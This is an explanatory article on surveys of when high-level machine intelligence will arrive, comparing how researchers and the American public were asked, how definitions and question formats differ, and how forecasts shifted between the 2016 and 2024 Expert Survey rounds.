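# Forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, and how the question's wording changes the answer

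## What do the surveys ask, and how do their definitions differ?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means a future state of technology in which machines outperform people at all or nearly all tasks. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys that asked people when they expected HLMI, the earliest from 1972, and more have followed. Some surveys asked AI researchers, while others asked experienced forecasters or the general public.

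The forecasts differ by decades. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The median respondent gave HLMI a 54% chance of existing by 2028, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by around 2061.

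The two results are not directly comparable, because one is a probability (54%), the other is a year (2061), and the two groups were asked about different events. The public may well expect HLMI a generation before the researchers do, as the results seem to suggest, but this comparison can't confirm it.

### Curves, years and probabilities

A person's uncertainty about when an event will happen can be drawn as a cumulative distribution function, or CDF, a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each year. The curve can rise or stay level, but it cannot fall, because whatever has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues threw out answers from 206 participants who broke this rule by giving lower probabilities for later years.

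The line need not reach 100% either, since it levels off lower for a person who thinks HLMI may never come. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, offered a box marked "never", and 28 of their 170 respondents ticked it instead of naming a year by which the probability would reach 90%.

Respondents typically give three points on a probability curve, and the researchers fit a smooth line through them. Zhang and colleagues explain one advantage of fitting a curve. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a high probability of happening by 7 July and it happens on 14 July. Judged only by the probability for 7 July, the forecast was bad, though most people would call it close. A curve has a value for every date, so it can be used to show that the forecast was close.

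These curves give two summary figures. The 50% year is the year in which a curve reaches 50%. The median probability is the middle value of all respondents' probabilities for a year chosen in advance. An invented example with three respondents, all answering in 2020, shows how the two figures relate.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2070 | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% | 50% | 90% | 2040 |
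| Ben | 10% | 30% | 50% | 2070 |
| Cleo | 60% | 80% | 95% | about 2028 |

The three people's median probability of HLMI by 2030 is 20%, and their median year for a 50% chance is 2040. A journalist could use the first figure to report that experts doubt HLMI will come by 2030, or the second to report that experts expect it in 2040. The two reports would not conflict, because both figures summarize the same opinions.

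A median probability from one survey is hard to compare with a 50% year from another. A forecast of "20% by 2030" alone doesn't determine the 50% year, which could be 2032 if the probability rises steeply or 2100 if it rises slowly. The conversion is easy only when the median probability is near 50%. If the middle respondent gives exactly 50% by 2040, then half the group gives at least 50% by that year, so the median 50% year is also 2040.

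The American public's median of 54% by 2028 means that at least half the respondents had their 50% year in 2028 or earlier. GovAI also applied the method that Grace and colleagues had used on the researchers' answers to the public's answers, and got a 50% year of 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers. The gap therefore remains when both groups' answers are expressed in the same units. The surveys still differ in what they showed respondents.

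### Five definitions

Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI for a survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined it by ability rather than inner nature, as machine intelligence that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because those terms already had followers and opponents, and they feared that using them would tie the questionnaire to particular opinions. They also thought "human-level intelligence" was elusive and likely to meet resistance.

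In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues made that wording stricter by requiring machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people. Their survey was the first round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has repeated since. They asked a smaller group of their respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over any occupation and do it better and more cheaply than people. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording are unlikely to explain changes in the answers between rounds.

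Baobao Zhang worked on the 2016 survey, the 2018 survey of Americans and another survey of machine-learning researchers in 2019, each of which used a different definition. The 2018 definition, given in full in GovAI's *Appendix B*, covers almost all economically relevant tasks and compares the machine with the median human. The 2019 definition replaces "almost all" with a number and specifies that the human is paid to do the work.

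| | Müller and Bostrom, experts, 2012–13 | GovAI, US public, 2018 | Zhang and colleagues, researchers, 2019 | ESPAI: HLMI | ESPAI: FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | "most human professions" | "almost all tasks" of economic relevance today | over 90% of economically relevant tasks | "every task" | "all occupations" |
| Human comparator | "a typical human" | "the median human (today) at each task" | "the median human paid to do that task in 2019" | "human workers" | "human workers" |
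| Cost | no requirement | no requirement | no requirement | "more cheaply" | "more cheaply" |
| Physical work | counts, but "most" leaves room for gaps | counts, but "almost all" leaves room for gaps | counts, with room for gaps of up to a tenth | counts in full | counts in full |
| Feasibility or adoption | HLMI must exist | HLMI must exist | HLMI must exist | "feasibility, not adoption" | "feasibility, not adoption" |
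| Conditions | science goes on undisrupted | none | none | science goes on undisrupted | none |

Every definition except the oldest also excludes work that the law requires a human to do, or where having a human do it is the point. The standard example is jury service.

### How much of the work, and which human

Changing the threshold from "over 90%" of tasks to "every" task can move the date by decades. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and machines master the 91st in 2035, the 99th in 2050 and the last in 2090. The 2019 definition is then met in 2035 and the every-task definition in 2090. In general, if machines become able to do task *i* in year *Tᵢ*, every-task HLMI arrives in the latest of the years *Tᵢ*, while the 90% version arrives once more than nine tenths of them have passed. Faster progress on the other 99 tasks would not bring the every-task date forward. Grace and colleagues concluded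 that, other things equal, surveys with less demanding definitions of HLMI should produce earlier dates.

Müller and Bostrom noticed afterwards that "most" is ambiguous. It could mean most of the professions on a list, or the professions that most working people do. A few occupations, such as shop assistant and driver, employ very large numbers of people, while many others employ hardly anyone. A machine could therefore master most of the professions on the list but not the ones most people work in, or the other way round. The 90% threshold has a similar problem, since it counts a task that takes up a million working days a year the same as one that takes up a hundred.

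Respondents probably read the phrase "the median human at each task" too quickly. The standard it sets depends on which people are counted. If the task is translating a contract from Portuguese into English, the median adult reads no Portuguese, and almost any translation program does better. The median among people who earn money translating such contracts is a competent professional, who is much harder to beat.

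The median person and the median paid worker are about equally good at things nearly everybody does, like recognising a face or crossing a crowded room. They differ greatly at surgery or tax law, and much paid work is similarly specialised. The GovAI question uses "median human" without reference to pay, so on a literal reading a machine passes at surgery by outperforming someone who has never operated. Perhaps few respondents read it that way, since the question's example of travel agents may have made them think of people at work. The 2019 wording removes the ambiguity by adding "paid to do that task".

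The "median human" comparator also changes from task to task, because the median performer at chess is not the same person as the median performer at ironing. A machine that meets the 2019 definition has to beat a translator at translating, a plumber at plumbing and a nurse at nursing, and so on through at least nine tenths of the tasks in the economy. Such a machine would have a far wider range of skills than any living person.

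GovAI also used a different test, comparison with one whole average person, in a 2017 pilot survey. It asked Americans about computer systems with "the intelligence of an average human being", and the respondents again expected them early. GovAI presents this as a repeat of the question with the 2016 researchers' definition, and gives it as one reason to think that wording does not account for the gap between the public and experts. But the wording it prints does not include "every task" or any condition about cost. Zhang repeated GovAI's argument about the pilot in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. Zhang granted that the researchers' stricter definition might have caused some of the difference, but thought the difference was too large for that to fully explain it. That may be right, but the pilot is poor evidence for it, because GovAI did not give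 respondents the researchers' definition.

The older and stricter wordings leave open, in other ways, which humans machines are compared with. One expert wrote back to Müller and Bostrom that it was unclear what a "typical human" was, and answered only after some persuasion. ESPAI's "human workers" could mean ordinary workers or the best ones, and GovAI took the wording to mean better than all humans. ESPAI's question about folding laundry specifies the "median human clothing store employee", but for HLMI respondents have to choose the comparison themselves.

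The definitions also differ slightly in their dates. GovAI specified both the tasks and the humans as those of "today", and Zhang and colleagues specified workers as of 2019, while ESPAI sets no date. Under the two dated definitions, later gains in human skill, including those from working with AI tools, do not raise the standard AI must meet. The American question also excludes tasks that nobody did in 2018.

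### Cost and physical work

A robot surgeon that operates better than people at ten times the price would meet the first three definitions but not ESPAI's two. Grace and colleagues included cost because they were interested in consequences. They wrote that AI would change society profoundly if machines did all tasks more cost-effectively. The cost requirement can only delay the date, because machines must then do each task more cheaply as well as better. The length of the delay depends on how fast prices fall once machines can do the tasks, so respondents have to forecast that too.

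None of the five definitions excludes manual work. The 2019 survey makes this explicit by defining economically relevant tasks as those in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, so fitting pipes counts as well as drafting letters. The 90% threshold could be met while some manual tasks still require humans, but the every-task definition can't be met if even one does.

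*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the tasks in O\*NET but keeps only those that consist of text and that a language model could attempt, more than 6,000 in all. Experienced workers judged the models' output in over 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, success rates on most text-based tasks would reach 88% to 97% by 2030.

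That is fast progress, but it would still fall short of HLMI under any of the five definitions. The study excludes all manual work. Its quality standard is also lower, since "minimally sufficient quality" means only that the work is acceptable, whereas the 2019 definition requires better work than the median paid worker's.

### Feasible, achieved, adopted

ESPAI tells respondents to consider whether machines could do the work (feasibility), not whether employers and customers would actually use them for it (adoption). For narrower milestones, such as the laundry one, it defines feasibility as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system within a year if it chose to.

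The 2019 survey used a stage between these two. Zhang and colleagues asked when similar milestones would be "achieved and made public", because outsiders can check an announcement but not what a laboratory might have been able to do. This complicates comparison with 2016, since a milestone must be feasible before anyone can achieve it. An earlier date in 2019 than in 2016 would therefore show that opinion had moved, but a later date may only reflect the expected delay between a milestone becoming feasible and someone achieving it.

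The computer game Angry Birds may be an example of this delay. By 2022 no program had beaten the best human players in the annual competition. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have been feasible all along but that no large laboratory had tried, since the entrants were mostly academic groups with modest computing power. The organisers thought the problem was still too hard for existing methods. The competition results are consistent with both explanations.

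Adoption can come much later still. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it visibly affects society. They note that when American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector trailed the first installations by two to four decades. They add that software spreads faster, as ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Forecasts about different stages can seem to conflict when they don't. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts the technology by 2030 and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

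Under ESPAI's wording, FAOL requires only capability. The question includes the instruction about feasibility and refers to machines that "could be built" for any occupation, so FAOL could arrive while everyone still had a job. The same RAND report mistakenly describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well, which shows that even people who study the distinction can overlook it.

### Conditions

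Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and ESPAI has the same instruction for HLMI. The other three questions lack it. Suppose a respondent sees a 60% chance of HLMI arriving by 2060 if science carries on, and a 10% chance of a war or pandemic that would stop it from arriving by then. They would answer 60% with the instruction and 54% (0.9 × 60%) without it.

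The every-task definition's scope and cost requirement make the event harder to achieve, which pushes forecasts later. Its condition pushes them earlier, because respondents are told to ignore some of the ways the event could fail to happen. The size of this second effect depends on how much disaster a respondent was expecting, which the ESPAI question about HLMI doesn't measure.

### HLMI and AGI as labels

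Newspapers and company leaders more often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI) than of HLMI. Grace and colleagues meant their definition of HLMI to capture what people discuss under names such as "human-level AI" and "general AI", so the two terms cover roughly the same idea. But surveys about HLMI give respondents a definition, while AGI has no agreed one, and people who give a date for AGI may not say which definition they are using.

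Sarma and colleagues describe AGI as a family of related concepts, and the definitions they list vary widely. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which is close to the median-human definitions. Another definition requires AI to match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than matching the median worker but excludes manual labour. A third, based on the psychology of intelligence, gives a score, with GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The related term "transformative AI" is defined by the technology's effects, which must be as large as those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasting platforms write their own rules, and Sarma and colleagues judge that those of Metaculus set a lower bar than many common definitions.

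HLMI is a tidier label, but its meaning varies too. Zhang and colleagues use it for both "high-level" and "human-level" machine intelligence, and specify which only when they compare the two. The RAND report's summary defines HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, but its chapter on surveys misattributes Müller and Bostrom's much weaker wording, about most professions, to the survey by Grace and colleagues. A reader who trusted the quotation would think that AI researchers had given dates for a far easier event than the one they were asked about.

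### What can move an answer besides belief

Two people with the same expectations about technology can still end up behind different headline dates. Four things can do it:

- The definition. A forecaster can consistently give one year for nine tenths of tasks and a much later one for all of them.
- The format of the question. Some surveys name years and ask for probabilities (the fixed-years framing), and others name probabilities and ask for years (the fixed-probabilities framing). Grace and colleagues call the two logically equivalent, since both pick points off the same curve, but their respondents did not treat them that way.
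- The aggregation. Ada, Ben and Cleo have a median 50% year of 2040. The average of their three 50% years is 2046. Average their curves instead, joining the points with straight lines, and the result crosses 50% in about 2039.
- The respondents. Members of the public, authors of conference papers and practised forecasters bring different knowledge to the question, and those who choose to reply may differ from those who do not.

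## When do AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence?

Researchers who answered the most recent large survey, in December 2024, collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Researchers who answered the same question in 2016 gave a date of 2061. Most of that 19-year shift happened between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, which were only fourteen months apart.

### Polls before 2016

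Researchers have made such forecasts for over fifty years. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had founded an AI research group at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists. He asked how many years it would take computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and published the replies in 1973. Nearly everyone chose 20 years (1992), 50 years (2022) or more than 50 years, in about equal numbers.

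In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence about several AI milestones, including passing the Turing test (holding a typed conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Most of the 21 expected human-level AI within the next few decades, but they disagreed strongly about when the milestones would come, and even about their order. The group was unlikely to represent AI researchers as a whole, because people who attend a conference on general AI usually already think it is worth working on.

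Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 to try to get a broader sample. They defined HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The groups' median estimates of the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving differed by up to ten years. The median was 2040 among participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. It was 2050 for both members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and authors from a list of the hundred most cited in the field. Medians for the 90% year varied more, from 2065 at the artificial general intelligence conferences to 2093 in the Greek association. But the Greek group and the most-cited authors sent fewer than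 30 replies each, so a few different answers could have moved either group's median by years.

Michie, Baum and his colleagues, and Müller and Bostrom each asked about a different event and questioned a different kind of expert, so we can't infer a trend from their three polls. Finding out whether opinion is changing requires asking the same kind of people the same question more than once.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

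Katja Grace of AI Impacts led the ESPAI survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The case for asking AI researchers is that they know the technology and have watched it develop. But Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that could speed up or slow down AI development.

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and invited everyone who had published in these venues the previous year and whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI would have no special reason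 to reply. The organisers also paid respondents and sent many reminders. They tested the questions beforehand by having people take the survey and say aloud what they thought each question meant.

Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which is why 2,778 people took the 2023 survey but only 1,714 answers went into its HLMI forecast. Skipped questions explain little of that gap. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it, and the figure for the most-skipped question was 90%. Because the selection is random, the people who got the HLMI question should hold much the same views as those who didn't.

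To get a single date, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves fitted to each person's answers and took the year when the average reached 50%.

| Round | When researchers answered | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | 50% year for HLMI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | authors at two venues | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | authors at two venues | 738 | 2060 | 37–38 |
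| 2023 | October 2023 | authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | authors at six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, which reported the results after AI Impacts published them in September 2026. AI Impacts had sent 19,874 invitations for that round and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

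Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a wait of 37 years from 2022, and Portfolio also uses 2059. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both take judgement, so two write-ups of the same answers can easily differ by a year.

### What the four rounds found

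The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. The expected wait fell from 45 years to about 38, nearly all of it because six years had passed. Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 using a less demanding definition, and their forecast was 2060.

The 2016 survey also asked researchers when machines would be able to do 18 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Grace and colleagues compared the later rounds with 2016 and found that the forecasts had moved later for 15 of these tasks and earlier for three. Yet the forecast date for machines doing every task stayed the same or moved earlier. Perhaps researchers don't estimate the date for HLMI by thinking through the tasks it would involve.

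In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. About fourteen months after that, it had moved another five years earlier.

In the combined forecast, the date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved two years earlier, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey, while the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The 10% date had little room to move further, because 2027 was only about four years away when the researchers answered in October 2023. A 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task within four years is still substantial, and headlines about the 2047 date leave it out.

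Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Suppose a researcher has worked on machine translation for ten years and thinks the area covered a third of the distance in that time. At the same speed, the remaining two thirds would take another twenty years. In 2023 the median projection from this method was 19 years, not far from the 24 years obtained by asking about HLMI directly.

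That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 19 years is the wait for a typical area of AI, while HLMI depends on the slowest area. The projection should therefore be earlier than the HLMI forecast, as it was, but we don't know how much earlier it should be. The projection also assumes that progress continues at a constant speed. In 2023, 60% of respondents said that their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time working in it, and only 17% said that the first half was faster. If progress keeps accelerating, even the slow areas will arrive sooner than they would at a constant speed.

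### Why did the date fall by 13 years?

The 2022 survey round closed on 3 August, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. The next round opened on 5 October 2023. By then, AI had progressed in many areas, many people had signed two public letters about its dangers, and governments had begun to discuss how to regulate it. Grace and colleagues describe these events as the background to the 2023 survey.

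What researchers had seen AI systems do in those months probably caused the drop, but the survey can't confirm this because it didn't ask people why they had picked their dates. The other possible explanations are easier to check.

AI Impacts kept the same definition of HLMI in 2023 but invited researchers who had published at six venues, up from two. If researchers at the four new venues had always expected HLMI sooner, the average date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found that they held similar opinions.

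That comparison is limited because ESPAI doesn't follow the same people between rounds. Each round goes to people who published recently, and a fast-growing field has many newcomers. If newcomers expect HLMI earlier than the people they replace, the forecast date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. But turnover would have to be enormous to move the date by 13 years in fourteen months, so it can hardly be the main reason.

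The drop could also have arisen by chance, if the people who replied in 2023 happened to expect earlier dates than those who replied in 2022. To check this, Grace and colleagues ran a significance test on the respondents who had named years for given probabilities. Each of them had stated a 50% year directly, so the two rounds were simple to compare.

Yuen's test, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers in each group and compares the averages of the rest, gave *p* = 0.0001 for the difference between the 2022 and 2023 forecasts. If researchers had held the same views in both years, a difference at least this large would have appeared about once in 10,000 tries. HLMI forecasts need this trimming because a few extreme answers can distort a plain average. If 99 people answer "30 years" and one answers "10,000 years", the average is about 130 years, though nobody gave an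 answer close to that.

So the shift wasn't due to chance in who was sampled. But the test can't correct for people with particular views being more likely to reply, and it doesn't show whether the new date is more accurate than the old one.

The shift toward earlier dates also doesn't depend on the format of the question. Half of the 2023 respondents got a version that tends to produce later dates, and their answers still gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022.

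Researchers may have learned something from the new systems about how close HLMI is, or they may have been caught up in the general excitement, and it is hard to tell which. In the 2024 round, the forecast date came five years closer. This is slight evidence against excitement alone, because a passing reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 might have faded once the novelty wore off. But AI stayed in the news throughout 2024, so excitement could still explain much of the change.

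The forecasts for individual tasks seem to fit badly with the idea that researchers had learned something. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds, 21 had a 50% year that moved earlier and 11 had one that moved later, and the average change was just one year. It seems odd that researchers changed their forecasts so little for tasks such as laundry, essays and computer code when they changed their forecast for all tasks together so much.

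Part of the answer is that researchers already expected most of these tasks soon, and a task expected in four years can't come 13 years closer. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 33 of the survey's 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. AI Impacts had also kept every task from 2016 on the list, even those that AI might already have been able to do.

The HLMI forecast still moved further in proportion to the expected wait. That wait shrank by about a third, while a one-year shift is only a tenth of the wait for a task ten years off, or a fifth for one five years off. One possible reason is that ChatGPT was a single system that could write essays, translate and produce code, while earlier programs had mostly been built for one job. Someone who saw it might not change their date for any particular task by much, but still conclude that AI would become able to do all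 the tasks at about the same time. The survey has no question that could test this.

### How much do researchers disagree?

Grace and colleagues drew a 95% confidence interval around each year's average curve. The interval for 2023 is visibly narrower than the one for 2022 because more people answered. Researchers had not moved closer to agreement, as Grace and colleagues point out.

A confidence interval of this kind measures how precisely a sample pins down an average. For a simple average, it extends roughly

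1.96 × *s* / √*n*

to either side, where *s* is the standard deviation (a measure of how far apart the individual answers are) and *n* is the number of people. Suppose, to invent a figure, that researchers' 50% years have a standard deviation of 40 years. A survey of 700 people then gives the average to within about three years either way, and a survey of 2,800 people gives it to within about a year and a half. The researchers are exactly as far apart in both cases. ESPAI's interval belongs to a curve and not to a single average, but it shrinks for the same reason, and the 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the 2022 one.

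The interval shows how precisely we know the average opinion of AI researchers, but people can also misread it as a range of dates within which HLMI will probably arrive. With enough respondents, it would shrink to almost nothing even if the average opinion were wrong by fifty years.

The average curve doesn't show how much researchers disagree. It gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Ten researchers would produce that average if each of them thought the chance was 10%, or if one was certain that HLMI would arrive by then and the other nine were certain that it wouldn't.

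The real respondents disagreed with one another, and many were also unsure of their own answers. To show the range, Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of individual curves behind the average, and AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results said that individuals "disagreed a lot". Some of this disagreement follows a pattern. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds, for instance, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI well before those who took theirs in North America. Grace and colleagues observe that one of the few things respondents broadly agreed on was how open the future looked.

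"AI researchers expect HLMI in 2042" is a poor summary of the latest round, because 2042 is the year when the average of researchers' different forecast curves crosses 50%. Few researchers may name that year as their own best guess.

### Since December 2024

The newest ESPAI answers are from December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published them, so the respondents had not seen any of the models released since. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the beginning of the age of AGI, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Greek site Insider.gr.

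The same researchers would probably give an earlier date today, because each round so far has produced an earlier date than the one before. The three changes so far were one year, 13 years and five years, which is too irregular to predict how much earlier the next date would be.

A more recent poll can't fill the gap. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 authors of AI and machine-learning papers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the results. Cybernews asked about AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. This definition leaves out manual work and has no cost requirement, so it is a much easier standard than ESPAI's.

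The researchers nevertheless disagreed widely, even about whether AGI already exists. Of the 103 researchers, 22.3% said that it does, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Another 3.9% said that nobody will ever build it. The remaining 30% or so gave a later date or none.

With so few respondents, each percentage point is about one person, and the first figure could easily be eight points too high or too low. Some 23 people said that AGI exists, but only 20 of the 103 said that current methods are sufficient to build it, so at least three must believe that AGI is already here without being sure that today's methods can produce it. They may have answered in a hurry, or had a stricter idea of AGI in mind for one question than for the other.

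## When does the general public expect it?

Members of the public have usually given earlier dates than AI researchers, often decades earlier. In 2018, when researchers' latest forecast was 2061, a representative sample of Americans thought HLMI had about a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024, more than a quarter of Americans said that an AI as smart as a human already existed. Some of the difference comes from how pollsters asked the question and counted the answers, but probably not all of it.

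### The 2018 survey of Americans

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe designed for GovAI and describe in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. It then selected 2,000 of them to match the population in gender, age, race and education, and weighted their answers to represent all American adults.

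Respondents read the median-human definition of HLMI, with one example of a task, asking the "subtle common-sense questions" that a travel agent would ask. Zhang and Dafoe then asked how likely it was that HLMI would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI published these summary figures:

| | By 2028 | By 2038 | By 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Median | 54% | 70% | 88% |
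| Mean | 54% | 70% | 80% |
| Upper quartile | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Median, people with a computing or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Mean, people with a computing or engineering degree | 48% | 67% | 69% |

Americans disagreed a good deal about whether HLMI would arrive by 2028. At least a quarter gave it a 30% chance or less, and at least a quarter gave it 70% or more. The 195 respondents with computing or engineering degrees were slightly less confident than the rest that it would arrive by 2028 and much less confident that it would arrive by 2068, but they still expected it far sooner than the researchers did.

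GovAI's other headline figure, a 50% chance by 2026, comes from averaging curves fitted to the same answers, as Grace and colleagues had done for the researchers. The average answer for 2028 was above 50%, so the average curve had to cross 50% before then. But the exact year depends on the shape of curve GovAI chose, because nobody gave a probability for any year before 2028. GovAI also left out the survey weights for this calculation, so the result describes the 2,000 respondents and only approximates the country.

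### Where the 54% comes from

The instructions mention a slider from 0% to 100%, but the published answer choices are seven ranges and "I don't know". Zhang and Dafoe turned each range into a single number near its middle. The last three columns show the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| Answer | Counted as | In 10 years | In 20 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | 2.5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
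| 5–20% | 12.5% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| 20–40% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 50% | 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 60–80% | 70% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| More than 95% | 97.5% | 7% | 18% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | the average of the other answers | 13% | 14% | 16% |

The 54% median comes from the "I don't know" answers in the last row, since none of the seven numbers is 54%. Zhang and Dafoe replaced each "I don't know" with the average of the other answers, which is 54% for the ten-year question. About 48% of the sample is then below 54%, 13% is at 54% and 39% is above it, so the median falls among the replaced answers.

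Without those people, the median answer for 2028 falls in the 40–60% range, which Zhang and Dafoe count as 50%. The medians for 2038 and 2068 are 70% and 88% with or without them. The correction is small, but the answers aren't precise enough to support the claim that "the median American gives HLMI a 54% chance by 2028."

At least half of those who gave a forecast probably thought HLMI had an even or better chance of arriving by 2028. About 45% of them put the chance above 60%, and 23% chose the range from 40% to 60%. Only about a fifth of the people in that middle range need to have meant 50% or more for the total to reach half.

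### Did people say 50% because they had no idea?

People often say "fifty-fifty" about things they know nothing about, and this questionnaire made that easy by labeling its middle answer "Equally likely as unlikely". The answer ranges were also symmetrical, so people who picked at random would average 50% for any event in any year.

The people who chose the middle answer do not explain the early date, though. Leaving them out of the ten-year results raises the median to the 60–80% range, because more of the remaining people chose answers above the middle than below it. For the median to fall below 40%, nearly four fifths of those who chose the middle answer would have to have privately believed the probability was under 40%. Some of them may have, but so large a share seems unlikely.

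A general tendency to give middling probabilities is harder to dismiss. In the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe showed each respondent five of 15 global risks and asked how likely each was to happen within ten years, using the same seven answer ranges. The average likelihood was between 45% and 69% for all 15. Americans gave a 49% chance to someone killing large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction, and a 54% chance to a water crisis. HLMI, at 54%, was in the middle of this list. The figure for 2028 may therefore reflect little about AI in particular, because Americans gave similar odds to almost any large event in the coming decade.

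The public's answers for 2068 are better evidence. They averaged 80%, and 41% of respondents chose the highest range. Neither random answers nor a tendency to answer 50% could produce those results. The researchers' combined forecast had reached only 50% by 2061, so a tendency to answer 50% would have pulled the public's average down towards theirs and can't explain why it was higher. Most Americans in 2018 did seem to expect HLMI within fifty years, even if many had no real opinion about the next ten.

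### Does the definition explain the gap?

The American public was given a definition that was easier to meet than the one given to researchers. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledged that this could explain the difference in dates, but they doubted that it did, for two reasons.

They judged the gap too large to come from the difference in definitions, but they didn't test this by giving the two definitions to comparable groups and comparing the forecast dates.

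They also cited their pilot survey, which they ran on 13 and 14 July 2017 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs. Its respondents gave human-level AI a median probability of 44% by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067. But the pilot asked about AI that matches an average human, while the question put to the researchers used the every-task definition.

In the pilot, Americans gave early dates under two fairly easy definitions. The pilot doesn't show what dates they would have given under the hard one, so the argument rests on the authors' sense that the gap was too big.

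Better evidence comes from a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues gave machine-learning researchers an easier definition: machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks. The researchers' combined forecast was 2060, which is 34 years after the public's 2026 and almost the same gap as before. The two wordings still differ, because the researchers had to compare machines with people paid to do each task and the public did not. A member of the public who took "the median human" literally was therefore considering an easier event. Still, Zhang and Dafoe's conclusion was probably mostly right, even though the pilot doesn't support it.

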